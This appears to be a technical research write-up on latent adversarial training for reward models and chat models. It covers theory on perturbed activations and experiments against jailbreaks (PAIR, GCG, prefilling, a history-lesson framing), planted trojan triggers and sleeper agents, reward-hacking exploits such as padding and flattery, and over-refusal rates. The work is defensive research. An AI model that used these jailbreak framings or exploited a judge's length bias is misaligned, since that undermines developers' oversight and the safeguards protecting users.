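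In another comment on the post, Jozdien asked why LAT wouldn't push even a non-deceptive model towards encrypted internals, since encryption would also protect it from the adversary. Stephen Casper, who later led the work on unforeseen failures, replied that in general it wouldn't. He argued that a model could encrypt its internals only to the extent that it knew and could manipulate its own activations, which would be a significant challenge.

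The reply addresses deliberate concealment, but Jozdien's objection doesn't depend on it. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss under perturbation, even if the model has no information about its own activations.

Suppose the lower layers start to double every activation and the upper layers halve them again. The model's output on ordinary inputs stays the same, but a perturbation of length ε now has half the effect it had before. The loss under attack can fall even though the model is no better at recognising exploits. An exploit that used to be ε away from a training example is now 2ε away, outside the ball.

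Scaling the perturbations in proportion to the activations would close this loophole. Casper and colleagues' normalised distance does roughly this by scaling each change by how much the activation normally varies. Scaling wouldn't necessarily stop more complicated changes that make the activations harder to search. A fall in the training loss is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the model also does better on real attacks.

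### Errors below the perturbed layer

A perturbation at one layer tests only the layers above it. If a judge's lower layers produce the same activations for a padded answer as for a thorough one, its upper layers must give both answers the same score. No change to the upper layers can make the scores differ, however thoroughly the adversary searches.

Exactly equal activations are rare, because a language model keeps a vector for each token and different texts usually produce at least slightly different vectors. But activations that are merely close can also cause errors. Suppose the thorough answer is at (2, −1), the padded answer is at (2.1, −1), and ε is 0.5. LAT trains the judge to approve of everything within 0.5 of the thorough answer, which includes the padded one. This would make the judge's mistaken approval of the padded answer more stable. Coverage therefore requires that the exploit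 and the nearby training example have the same correct output.

Training also updates the lower layers, so they could learn to separate the two answers. But if the training data contain no padded answers, the loss does not directly train them to do so, and any separation would be a side effect of learning something else.

Perturbing an earlier layer leaves fewer layers below it where such errors can arise. At the embeddings, f has only looked up a vector for each token, so it hasn't yet merged different texts into one interpretation, but texts with similar meanings may still be far apart. Perturbing several layers at once, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, reduces the dependence on the choice of any one layer, but it can't add a distinction that the network never learned to make.

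### Text that adds tokens

The definition of coverage subtracts the activations of one input from those of another, which only works if both have the same number of tokens. Adding a ten-token sentence to a 50-token response raises the number of activations at a layer from 204,800 to 245,760. The adversary can only perturb the vectors at the original 50 positions, so no perturbation directly represents the longer response.

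The adversary might still imitate the effects of the extra text. Attention passes information between token positions, so a sentence inserted near the start can change the vectors at later positions, and perturbing those vectors could have a similar effect. However, when the sentence is actually in the input, the upper layers could also attend to the vectors at its own positions, which the perturbed network doesn't have.

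In most current language models, text added at the end doesn't change any of the original vectors, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The added text affects a reward model's score by creating new positions, and the model computes its score from the last one. To imitate this, the adversary would have to make the original last token lead to the same score as the new one.

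Training might correct the judge's response to a perturbation but not its response to added text, because the two reach the score through different computations. Many known exploits add text, such as padding or inserted sentences. In experiments on reward models, robustness to perturbations has transferred only weakly to injected sentences.

### Activations that no input produces

LAT also trains on many activations that can never occur. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible 50-token inputs. A ball in activation space contains infinitely many points, so almost all of them correspond to no input of that length.

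Training the model to behave correctly at activations no input can produce uses capacity it could use for real inputs. The inner adversary can make this worse because it searches for the highest loss, whether or not any input could produce the perturbed activations. If an impossible perturbation gives a loss of 3 and a real exploit gives a loss of 2, a perfect search returns the impossible one. Training may eventually reduce both losses, but with limited capacity or training time, the search may never reach the exploit.

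Hubinger's version of relaxed adversarial training would give the impossible case no weight, because it weights each case by how likely it is to arise. LAT only bounds the perturbation and, in some versions, adds rough restrictions such as clipping each activation to the range seen in the batch. Weighting by probability would require a good model of deployment inputs, which Hubinger acknowledges is hard to obtain. For a judge, that model would have to include responses from policies that don't exist yet.

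Casper and colleagues regard the unreachable activations as useful because they could help LAT cover failures that developers miss. If the adversary could only use activations from known inputs, training would cover nothing beyond those inputs.

The RSA example shows how an impossible state can be useful. Suppose LAT takes the activations for an ordinary sentence and changes only the part that records whether the input contains the factors. Perhaps no real input produces this combination, because the sentence doesn't contain the factors. But if the model learns to behave well in this state, it may also behave well when someone supplies the real factors, since both cases use the same faulty computation. LAT could therefore protect against an exploit that doesn't meet the three conditions for coverage, which are sufficient but not necessary.

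This protection depends on the perturbation and the exploit causing the failure through the same computation. If the perturbation disrupts a process that no real input would disrupt, training on it is wasted. The loss looks the same in both cases, so developers have to test the trained model on attacks it hasn't seen to tell them apart.

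## Theory: what changes when the trained model is a judge

A chat model should refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, even when an adversary perturbs its activations. The perturbation changes how the model represents the request, but the request is still harmful. Refusal training can therefore use the same correct output for every perturbation the inner adversary finds.

The right score depends on the response, so a judge has no constant correct answer of this kind. Suppose a judge reads a mediocre answer and the inner adversary looks for the perturbation that raises the score most. The adversary might produce the activations of an exploit, which would be useful for training. But it might also produce the activations of a better answer, and latent adversarial training (LAT) would then teach the judge to give that answer a low score.

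The low score is still correct for the text, which hasn't changed, but the layers above the perturbation receive only the activations. If a real, better answer ever produces the same activations, those layers must give it the same low score.

Refusal training has a milder form of this problem. A perturbed harmful request may have the same activations as a harmless one, and the model may then learn to refuse both. Developers can tolerate a little over-refusal, and the loss on ordinary conversations limits it. A judge has to distinguish between responses that differ only slightly in quality, so much less of this kind of error is acceptable.

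### The objective for a reward model

As before, f stands for the layers below the perturbation and g for the layers above it, which now end in a single score. The Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses to one prompt, so the adversary gets a perturbation for each:

min over θ of the average over pairs of [ max over δ₁, δ₂ of −log σ( g(f(chosen) + δ₁) − g(f(rejected) + δ₂) ) ],

where neither δ₁ nor δ₂ may be longer than ε. The difference between the two scores is the margin. A smaller margin means a higher loss, so the adversary lowers the score of the chosen response and raises the score of the rejected one.

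The distinction between targeted and untargeted LAT disappears for a reward model, because its ranking can only be right or wrong. An untargeted adversary maximises −log σ(margin), while a targeted one minimises the loss with the labels reversed, −log σ(−margin). Both make the margin as low as possible. An untargeted attack on a chat model, by contrast, can succeed by making it produce gibberish.

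Tamber and colleagues perturb the embeddings and train the model on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under perturbation. Their adversary may perturb the embedding of every token, including prompt tokens.

### Perturbing the last layer

The effect of LAT is easiest to calculate at the last layer, where a reward model computes its score as r = w·h. Here h is the vector at the final token and w is the reward head's weight vector. Some models also add a constant, but it cancels in the difference between two scores.

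A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Among perturbations of length ε, the one that points directly against w lowers the score most, by ε‖w‖. The one that points along w raises it by the same amount. The adversary uses the first on the chosen response and the second on the rejected response, so a margin of m becomes

m − 2ε‖w‖.

For example, let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let h(chosen) − h(rejected) = (1, 0.5). The margin is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. If ε = 0.2, the adversary can reduce it by 2 × 0.2 × 5 = 2, which leaves 3. The loss rises from about 0.007 to 0.049.

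LAT at the last layer therefore amounts to requiring a larger margin relative to ‖w‖. Doubling w doesn't help the judge resist a reversal, because it doubles both the margin and the amount the adversary can remove. The adversary also pushes along the same line for every response, so the search can't reveal anything about a particular exploit.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a closely related formula. They consider a group of responses to one prompt and define a response's advantage as its score minus the group's average. If noise affects the last-layer activations, the sign of the advantage is safe up to a radius of

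|advantage| / ‖w‖.

In a group containing only the two responses above, the chosen response has an advantage of 2.5, and the radius is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. This matches the earlier calculation, in which ε = 0.5 reduces the margin to zero. Because ‖w‖ is the same for every response, the radius adds no information beyond the size of the advantage. The researchers' main method perturbs the reward head instead of the activations.

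At earlier layers, the adversary's effect can vary from one response to another. Let G be the length of the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, which measures how steeply the score changes around a response. For small ε, the worst-case margin is roughly

m − ε(G(chosen) + G(rejected)).

With a margin of 5, gradients of length 2 and 9, and ε = 0.2, the margin falls to 5 − 0.2 × (2 + 9) = 2.8. Most of the drop comes from the rejected response, whose gradient of 9 means that a small change could raise its score sharply. Training can reduce this drop by making the score less steep there. If exploits work by pushing activations up such slopes, LAT at an earlier layer could help in a way that a larger margin at the last layer would not.

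### How large the perturbation can be

In the example, the activations of the two responses are √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 apart. If ε is at least half this distance, or about 0.56, the adversary can move both activations to their midpoint by shifting the chosen response's by (−0.5, −0.25) and the rejected response's by (0.5, 0.25). Any upper layers then give the two responses the same score, so the worst-case loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

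The reward head w = (3, 4) fails slightly earlier, at ε = 0.5, because it doesn't point along the line between the two responses. A head that points along that line, in the direction (1, 0.5), can keep the right ranking until ε reaches 0.56. For ε between 0.5 and 0.56, training can still correct the ranking by rotating the head, but beyond 0.56 it has to move the activations further apart.

At ε = 1.12, the adversary can swap the two responses. The original head would then have a margin of −5 and a loss of about 5, while a judge that gave every response the same score would have a loss of only 0.69. So if ε is too large, training can favor a judge that doesn't distinguish between responses.

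The previous section derived the same kind of limit for any two examples with different correct outputs. For a reward model, the limit applies to every training pair, and some pairs may be very close. For example, two answers to an arithmetic question might differ only in the one digit that makes one of them wrong. An ε that suits a pair with large differences may make this pair impossible to rank.

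A developer could set ε separately for each pair, at perhaps a quarter of the distance between the two responses. That avoids the midpoint problem but gives the least protection to pairs whose responses are hardest to tell apart. It also doesn't help with wrong labels, because LAT requires a robust margin for mislabeled pairs too.

### When the activations grow

As the previous section explained, the lower layers can weaken the adversary by enlarging the activations. If the lower layers in the example multiply every activation by 10 and the reward head divides its weights by 10, w becomes (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. An adversary with ε = 0.2 can then reduce the margin by only 0.2. The loss under attack falls from 0.049 to about 0.008, although the judge ranks every response as before.

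Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, identified this loophole when they perturbed word embeddings. They closed it by normalising the embeddings, subtracting each entry's mean over the vocabulary and dividing by its standard deviation, both weighted by word frequency. The classifier could then no longer shrink the relative size of a perturbation by enlarging all its embeddings.

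Normalisation can also make training more stable. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that the lengths of embedding vectors vary more in larger models, which destabilises adversarial training. Normalising the embeddings before perturbing them substantially improved the fine-tuned models, and larger models benefited more.

For deeper layers, a developer could scale ε with the typical size of the activations, but should subtract the average activation before measuring that size. Otherwise, if every response shared an offset of length 100, a bound of 1% would allow perturbations of length 1, well above the example pair's limit of 0.56.

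With a fixed ε, the adversary has less room per token in a long response. A perturbation with a total L2 norm of 1 moves each token's vector by about 0.14 when spread evenly over 50 tokens, but by only 0.045 when spread over 500. This is a drawback because padding is a common exploit. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a similar problem with sentences of different lengths and makes ε depend on the number of values in the input.

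It isn't clear how much the loophole matters in practice. Casper and colleagues found that normalising made no clear difference, but they fine-tuned existing models, and the lower layers could change scale more over a longer training run.

### Choosing what to perturb

Developers can restrict the adversary so that the original label is more likely to remain correct. Each restriction relies on a different assumption and fails to cover some exploits.

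**Perturbing only bad responses.** The adversary could raise the score of the rejected response and leave the chosen one alone. This matches how policies exploit a judge, since policy training selects for bad responses with high scores. Low scores for good responses are also errors, but policy training tends to move away from those responses.

In the last-layer example, the worst-case margin becomes m − ε‖w‖ = 4, and the loss is about 0.018. The adversary now needs a perturbation as large as the full distance of 1.12 to make the two sets of activations identical, so the limit on ε doubles.

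This option assumes that no allowed perturbation turns the bad response into a good one. A rejected response is risky because it may be excellent and merely worse than its rival. Responses that are bad by construction are safer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, RRM, that compares a response with random responses to other prompts, and reports that this works well. For example, a soup recipe is a bad answer to a tax question, and a small perturbation of its activations is unlikely to make them represent a good one. But an exploit may be fluent and on topic, with activations far from the recipe's.

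Tamber and colleagues use another one-sided rule when they alter the text itself. If an altered response scores higher than the original, the penalty is the square of the increase. A rise from 1 to 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.25, and a fall to 0.5 gives none. The rule is safe for random typos and unrelated sentences, which almost never improve an answer. A developer could apply it to activations, but a gradient search for higher scores might well find a real improvement, which the rule would penalize.

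Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's activations in chat models. With a reward model, the developer could add the same perturbation to the prompt's activations for both responses. The responses can differ in length because their own tokens stay unperturbed. The adversary also can't simply move both responses' activations to a midpoint.

The assumption is that a small change in the prompt doesn't change which response is better. This is reasonable if one response is clear and the other is incoherent. It can fail when the right answer depends on a detail in the prompt. For example, "Madrid" is a better answer than "Paris" to a question about the capital of Spain, but not to the same question about France.

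Perturbing the prompt may also miss what makes an exploit work. Padding, for example, occurs in the response, and its effects may appear mainly in the activations at the response tokens. At the last layer, perturbing the prompt has no effect, because the reward head reads only the final token.

Miyato and colleagues also used a loss that needs no label, which penalises the KL divergence between the model's output on an ordinary example and its output on a perturbed one. A similar loss could train a judge to keep its score steady under perturbation, using unlabelled responses from a policy. These are easy to collect and may be closer to future exploits than the comparison data. However, the judge's current score becomes the target, so training would entrench any score that is already wrong.

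**Let the judge abstain.** Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers to become less confident as a perturbation grew. For a judge with two possible verdicts, their target probability for the correct verdict would be

(1 + λ)/2, where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ.

With no perturbation, the target is 100%. With ρ = 1, it falls to 75% when the perturbation is half the bound and to 50% at the bound. A larger ρ makes it fall faster. With ρ = 10, the target is about 67% at a tenth of the bound.

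Fading confidence helps when examples with different labels lie close together. In one analysis, two points lie exactly ε apart and have different labels. If one label is correct 30% of the time, the best classifier under ordinary adversarial training always chooses the more common label and is wrong 30% of the time. With fading confidence, a classifier can label both points correctly if λ is small enough at distance ε, because it no longer has to be certain about the region between them.

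Stutz and colleagues trained an image classifier against one type of perturbation and rejected any input on which it had low confidence. Robustness extended to larger perturbations and to types not used in training. Rejection is harder to apply in policy training because every response needs a reward. If an uncertain verdict gets an average reward, a weak policy can still gain by producing responses that the judge is uncertain about. If it gets a very low reward, the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar responses, including good ones.

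A reward model's single score doesn't directly indicate uncertainty, but a developer could subtract a penalty for instability. For instance, the reward could be r − εG, where G is the steepness of the score, as before. With ε = 0.2, a response with a score of 6 and a steepness of 10 would get 4, while one with a score of 5 and a steepness of 2 would get 4.6, so the more stable response would rank higher. At the last layer, though, G equals ‖w‖ for every response, so the penalty wouldn't change any ranking.

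The penalty works only if exploits have less stable scores than good responses do. A judge that has learned to reward length may do so smoothly and consistently, and padded answers would then have stable scores too.

An adversary could perturb a generative judge's activations at any position before its verdict letter, and training would raise the probability of the correct letter. This closely resembles LAT on a chat model, because the judge is also a language model that must produce a particular token.

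The choice of position matters because perturbing the tokens of response A may turn A into a better response and make the original verdict wrong. If the adversary perturbs only the analysis, the activations for both responses remain intact, so the correct verdict stays fixed, much as refusal does. The judge can then learn to look back at the responses when its analysis is misleading.

This option probably has the safest label, but it covers fewer exploits. It can help when a response misleads the judge during the analysis, but it helps less when the judge has misread the response before the analysis, because the activations the judge looks back at would contain the same mistake.

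### When robustness becomes insensitivity

A judge can also be too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. A model is too sensitive if its output changes after a small change to the input that doesn't affect the correct answer, and too invariant if its output stays the same when a small change does affect the correct answer. Ordinary adversarial training addresses the first error and can cause the second.

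The researchers demonstrated this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. It was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label for 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher edited 50 images within that limit to turn each digit into a different one, and human evaluators saw a new digit in 88% of them. The network agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the images because it kept giving the original labels, which was consistent with the guarantee but no longer correct.

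The underlying problem is that distance doesn't track meaning, so a large change can leave the correct answer unchanged and a small one can reverse it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the original task, because one could then use it to classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. The activations of a language model may provide a better distance measure than pixels do. But if distances between a judge's activations matched quality perfectly, the developer would already have the information needed for a perfect judge.

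LAT could even strengthen a bias towards length. Suppose the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by 2 on an activation that tracks length and by 0.3 on one that tracks accuracy. With ε = 0.2, the worst-case margin is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 for a judge that uses only accuracy, with w = (0, 1), and 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 for a judge that uses only length, with w = (1, 0). Training would favour the judge that uses length, and a policy could then exploit it by padding its responses.

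The training data might not expose the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues explain that an overly robust model can do well on standard tests if the data contain a misleading feature that is predictive and hard to perturb. In their images, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

One reply is to use a smaller ε. If no perturbation within the bound changes the correct answer, all the training labels are valid. This removes the direct conflict, but the digit experiments suggest it may not be enough. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 per pixel were more prone to excessive invariance than an undefended network. Networks trained with a bound of 0.2 made more of these errors on changes of 0.3 or more, so the insensitivity extended beyond that bound.

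A developer who knows which directions in activation space correspond to padding or flattery can also target the perturbation by restricting the adversary to those directions. *HARVE* (2026) estimates such directions from matched pairs of good and reward-hacking responses. It uses them to edit the reward head without further training, but LAT could use them to constrain its adversary.

Suppose the second activation in the example with w = (3, 4) tracks an exploit. An adversary with ε = 0.2 that can change only this activation reduces the margin from 5 to 5 − 2 × 0.2 × 4 = 3.4. Training can protect the judge by reducing the activation's weight of 4. If that weight falls to zero, as it would if the developer removed the direction from the reward head, the adversary has no effect and the margin is 3, but the judge loses any information about quality that the activation carried.

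This approach avoids much of the conflict with real differences in quality, but it requires examples of the exploit or something similar. It therefore loses part of LAT's main appeal, protection against failures nobody has found. An unrestricted adversary may reach more unknown exploits, but it is also more likely to change the correct score.

Developers also can't easily check whether a perturbation has changed the correct score. Tramèr and colleagues could show 40 people the altered digits and ask what they saw, but perturbed activations usually correspond to no text that people could read. The nearest substitute is to find real responses with similar activations and ask people to rank those. Even this may not be enough for a value judge, because the correct score for an unfamiliar output may depend on what people would approve of after reflection they haven't done. Nobody may know that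 score before or after the perturbation.

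## Experiments on refusal, withheld attacks and planted triggers

Researchers can't directly test a model against an exploit that nobody has found, so they use two substitutes. One is a withheld attack, a class of attack that they keep out of training and use only to test the trained model. The other is a trojan, a failure that they plant in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then train the model on data without the trigger and check whether the failure survives. In both cases the researchers know about the failure, but the training data contain no example of it.

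### Tests on three kinds of model

Casper and colleagues first tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to plant eight trojans, then fine-tuned it on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. For the two language models, ordinary adversarial training meant perturbing the token embeddings, so those experiments compare perturbing the embeddings with perturbing a deeper layer.

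Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, and developers differ in how much accuracy they are willing to give up. The researchers therefore trained many versions of each model with different perturbation bounds, tested them at several points in training, and plotted robustness against ordinary accuracy. The upper edge of the plot, called the Pareto frontier, shows the best robustness at each level of ordinary accuracy. A larger area under the frontier means better trade-offs.

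The image classifier was ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs. Four of its trojans used a square patch as the trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that already appeared in some images. Each trigger made the network give a wrong label that the researchers had picked at random. For the withheld attacks, they used 18 of the 20 attacks in an existing benchmark, leaving out the two that resembled those used in training.

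LAT produced every point on the frontier, both for the withheld attacks and for the trojans. Its improvement in the area under the frontier was larger than that of ordinary adversarial training by

- 68% on the withheld attacks,
- 68% on the patch trojans, and
- 1.5% on the natural-feature trojans.

Most of the networks that went through ordinary adversarial training became more vulnerable to the withheld attacks than they had been before it.

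The 1.5% figure may be the most relevant to judges, because length and flattery occur naturally in many responses and so are more like the natural features than like the patches. The gain may be small because the clean images also contained those features, with correct labels, so any further training would have weakened the trojans.

The large gains also came from perturbing activations at an unusual position in the network, after the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50, where only an averaging step and a linear layer remain. This is close to the last-layer case in the previous section, where LAT amounts to requiring a larger margin. The gains are real, but they don't show that the inner adversary found states resembling the withheld attacks.

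### The text classifier

Of the three models, the text classifier is the most similar to a judge because, like a reward model, it reads a text and returns a score. It was DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to recognise descriptions of people being injured.

The trojans were mislabeled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One described a robot doctor healing the reader and was labeled "injurious". The withheld attacks were texts that people had written to fool an earlier classifier of the same kind.

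Casper and colleagues measured performance as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen injurious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it resembles a reward model's accuracy on pairs.

Here LAT improved the area under the frontier by only 1.1% more than embedding-space training did on the human-written attacks, and by 1.0% more on the trojans. LAT did best in the middle of the frontier, where robustness and ordinary performance are most evenly balanced, but it wasn't better everywhere. The gain on withheld attacks was therefore much smaller for the model most like a judge than for the image classifier.

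The comparison with embedding-space training is a stricter test of LAT than it looks, because perturbing the embeddings is the shallowest form of the same idea. If the two methods perform similarly, perturbing a deeper layer added little, but both methods may still have worked.

In another respect the comparison favours LAT. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and comparing the results on both ordinary and attacked data. For the text classifier, they made this choice using the same task and robustness measure as in the main experiment. The withheld attacks were never used in training, but they influenced which layer the adversary perturbed. A developer worried about an undiscovered exploit couldn't choose the layer this way, because they would have no examples of the exploit to test against.

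### The chat model

For the chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat, each trojan linked a code word such as "alpha" or "bravo" to a nonsense sentence. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with the trojans mixed in. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable examples with each of the three methods and measured how much its loss rose on undesirable text and the nonsense sentences. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce that text.

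They ran the experiment separately on Anthropic's preference data and on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful answers. On BeaverTails, LAT suppressed undesirable text better than embedding-space training at every level of ordinary performance. On Anthropic's data, the loss on undesirable text rose and fell with the loss on desirable text under every method, probably because the two kinds of text were similar.

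LAT removed trojans better than embedding-space training on Anthropic's data but worse on BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same. A developer who didn't know the triggers would have had no way to tell which method to use.

Some runs strengthened the trojans. With certain settings and stopping times, the model became more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after the code word than it had been before the clean training. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations, so the adversary's search can't be the only cause. Casper and colleagues point to a similar result by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which adversarial training strengthened a planted behaviour. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the code words. A developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether a run had weakened or strengthened the trojan.

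Casper and colleagues conclude that LAT usually improves on ordinary adversarial training but is less predictable and takes more effort to configure. They didn't test any jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

### Targeted training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks. For the training data, Mistral-7B wrote harmful requests, Zephyr-7B answered them, and Llama-2 refused them. The researchers started with refusal training, then added perturbations to the embeddings, and then to four deeper layers.

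They tested the models with plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack:

- **PAIR:** a second language model rewrites the request repeatedly in response to the target's answers.
- **Prefilling:** the attacker writes the opening words of the target's answer.
- **AutoPrompt** and **GCG:** two methods that use gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply.
- **Many-shot with GCG:** the prompt contains many examples of compliance as well as an optimised string.

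None of these attacks appeared in the LAT training data. The results for Llama-3-8B, an open chat model from Meta, were as follows.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, success | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling, success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, success | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
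| GCG, success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG, success | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone made the PAIR attack succeed more often than it did against the original model. Adding perturbations cut the attack's success rate to 3.3%, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 2.6 points. The Llama-3 comparison doesn't include a model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so it can't separate the effect of perturbing the deeper layers from that of perturbing the embeddings.

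The Llama-2 experiment does include such a model. Refusal training with embedding perturbations reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks from 17.7% to 3.0%, of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3%, and of many-shot attacks from 20.8% to zero. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but little room for improvement remained. As with the text classifier, most of the improvement seems to have come from perturbing the embeddings.

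### Compute and grading

Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial strings found by GCG. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while LAT combined with embedding perturbations took nine times as many. The gap in GPU time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much as the LAT combination. On Llama-2, the LAT model did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

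R2D2 was strongest against GCG, the attack it had trained on. GCG succeeded against R2D2 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the model trained with embedding perturbations. PAIR, which neither model had trained on, succeeded 6.5% of the time against R2D2 and 3.0% against the model trained with embedding perturbations.

These percentages depend on the learned grader used to judge whether each attack worked. The main grader, StrongREJECT, used GPT-4o. After checking some outputs by hand, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the attacks graded as successful had failed. They also tried a second grader, from the HarmBench benchmark, which counted far more successes. For many-shot attacks on the original Llama-2, the success rate was 20.8% with StrongREJECT and 94.9% with the HarmBench grader.

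The choice of grader can also change a comparison between methods. With StrongREJECT, PAIR succeeded about twice as often against R2D2 as against the model trained with embedding perturbations, but with the HarmBench grader the rates were nearly equal, at 18.0% and 17.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar overall trends with both graders, but differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence that one method is better.

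The researchers also attacked the Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively hard to jailbreak, but they succeeded without gradients or search by framing a request as a question about a history lesson.

### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

In another experiment on Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the targeted adversary with an untargeted one. This harmed general performance less. The resulting model was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG.

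A likely reason for the advantage of targeting is that an untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, and training against nonsense does little to prevent harmful answers. A reward model wouldn't gain this advantage, because its targeted and untargeted adversaries are the same.

### Removing trojans without the trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove trojans from five chat models that Rando and colleagues (2024) had built for a competition. Each model had a secret keyword that made it answer harmful requests. Sheshadri's team assumed that the developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't know the keyword.

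They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without LAT, on pairs of harmless and harmful answers. A reward model then scored the trained models' answers, giving safer answers higher scores.

DPO alone did little to weaken most of the trojans, and it strengthened one. DPO with LAT weakened all five. For example, with the keyword "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, the original model scored −7.0, compared with −1.3 after DPO and 2.8 after DPO with LAT.

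DPO with LAT did not completely remove the trojans. The "SpyL4bb" model scored 3.9 without its keyword and about 1.1 lower with it. The keyword "ILoveAppleJuice" had a larger effect, lowering the score from 3.9 to 0.0.

The researchers also trained on approximate keywords that a competition team had reconstructed. These usually helped, but LAT helped more. For one trojan, whose keyword was a string of digits and symbols, DPO scored −8.7 alone and −4.2 with the reconstruction. DPO with LAT scored 2.7 without the reconstruction and 3.8 with it. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point, although one model trained with reconstructed keywords scored 2.3 points lower than with DPO.

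Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on Rando's models, so their suggestion that it solves the "sleeper agent" problem goes beyond the evidence. The problem is named after models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and the experiment did not use those models. All five of Rando's trojans also caused the same failure, harmful compliance, which was the inner adversary's objective. In Casper's chat model, the trojans produced nonsense sentences unrelated to the adversary's objective, and LAT's results were mixed. LAT seems more dependable when the developer already knows what the failure looks like.

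### Removing knowledge

The same paper applied LAT to unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. These experiments are relevant to whether LAT removes the cause of a failure or only makes the failure harder to trigger.

In one experiment, Llama-2 was trained to forget the Harry Potter books and then tested to see whether the knowledge could be brought back, for instance by asking in Spanish or by putting a summary of the books in the prompt. On a familiarity scale from 0 to 1, adding LAT reduced the score from 0.038 to 0.012 in Spanish and from 0.116 to 0.039 with the summary. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points.

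Another experiment removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks from Zephyr-7B. Training used documents and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning had to carry over to a new format. Adding LAT to one unlearning method reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

However, most of the knowledge was easy to recover. The researchers retrained the models on two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 steps. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had. So LAT made relearning harder, but much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The researchers write that their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

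### Adversaries with more variety

Later work has focused on the variety of the perturbations. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen and colleagues tested their claim that fixed harmful answers make the adversary too narrow. They compared their target-free method with four earlier ones on the open chat models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The earlier methods were targeted LAT; ReFAT and DeepRefusal, which remove a refusal direction; and DAT, which varies the harmful prompts. All five methods trained the same set of adapter weights on the same base models.

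The tests covered seven kinds of attack. One was GCG, and another was TAP, which refines its prompts using feedback, much as PAIR does. Three others, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and FewShot, rely on long templates. The last two were a multilingual attack, which translates the request, and CodeChameleon, which disguises it as a coding task.

The harm score comes from a StrongREJECT grader and runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores for safer models. The table shows harm scores averaged over the seven attacks. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal by counting refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, taken from the OR-Bench benchmark.

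| Method | Harm: Qwen | Harm: Llama | Harm: Mistral | Over-refusal: Qwen | Over-refusal: Llama | Over-refusal: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 16.7% | 29.9% | 3.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 18.1% | 32.3% | 3.9% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 15.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
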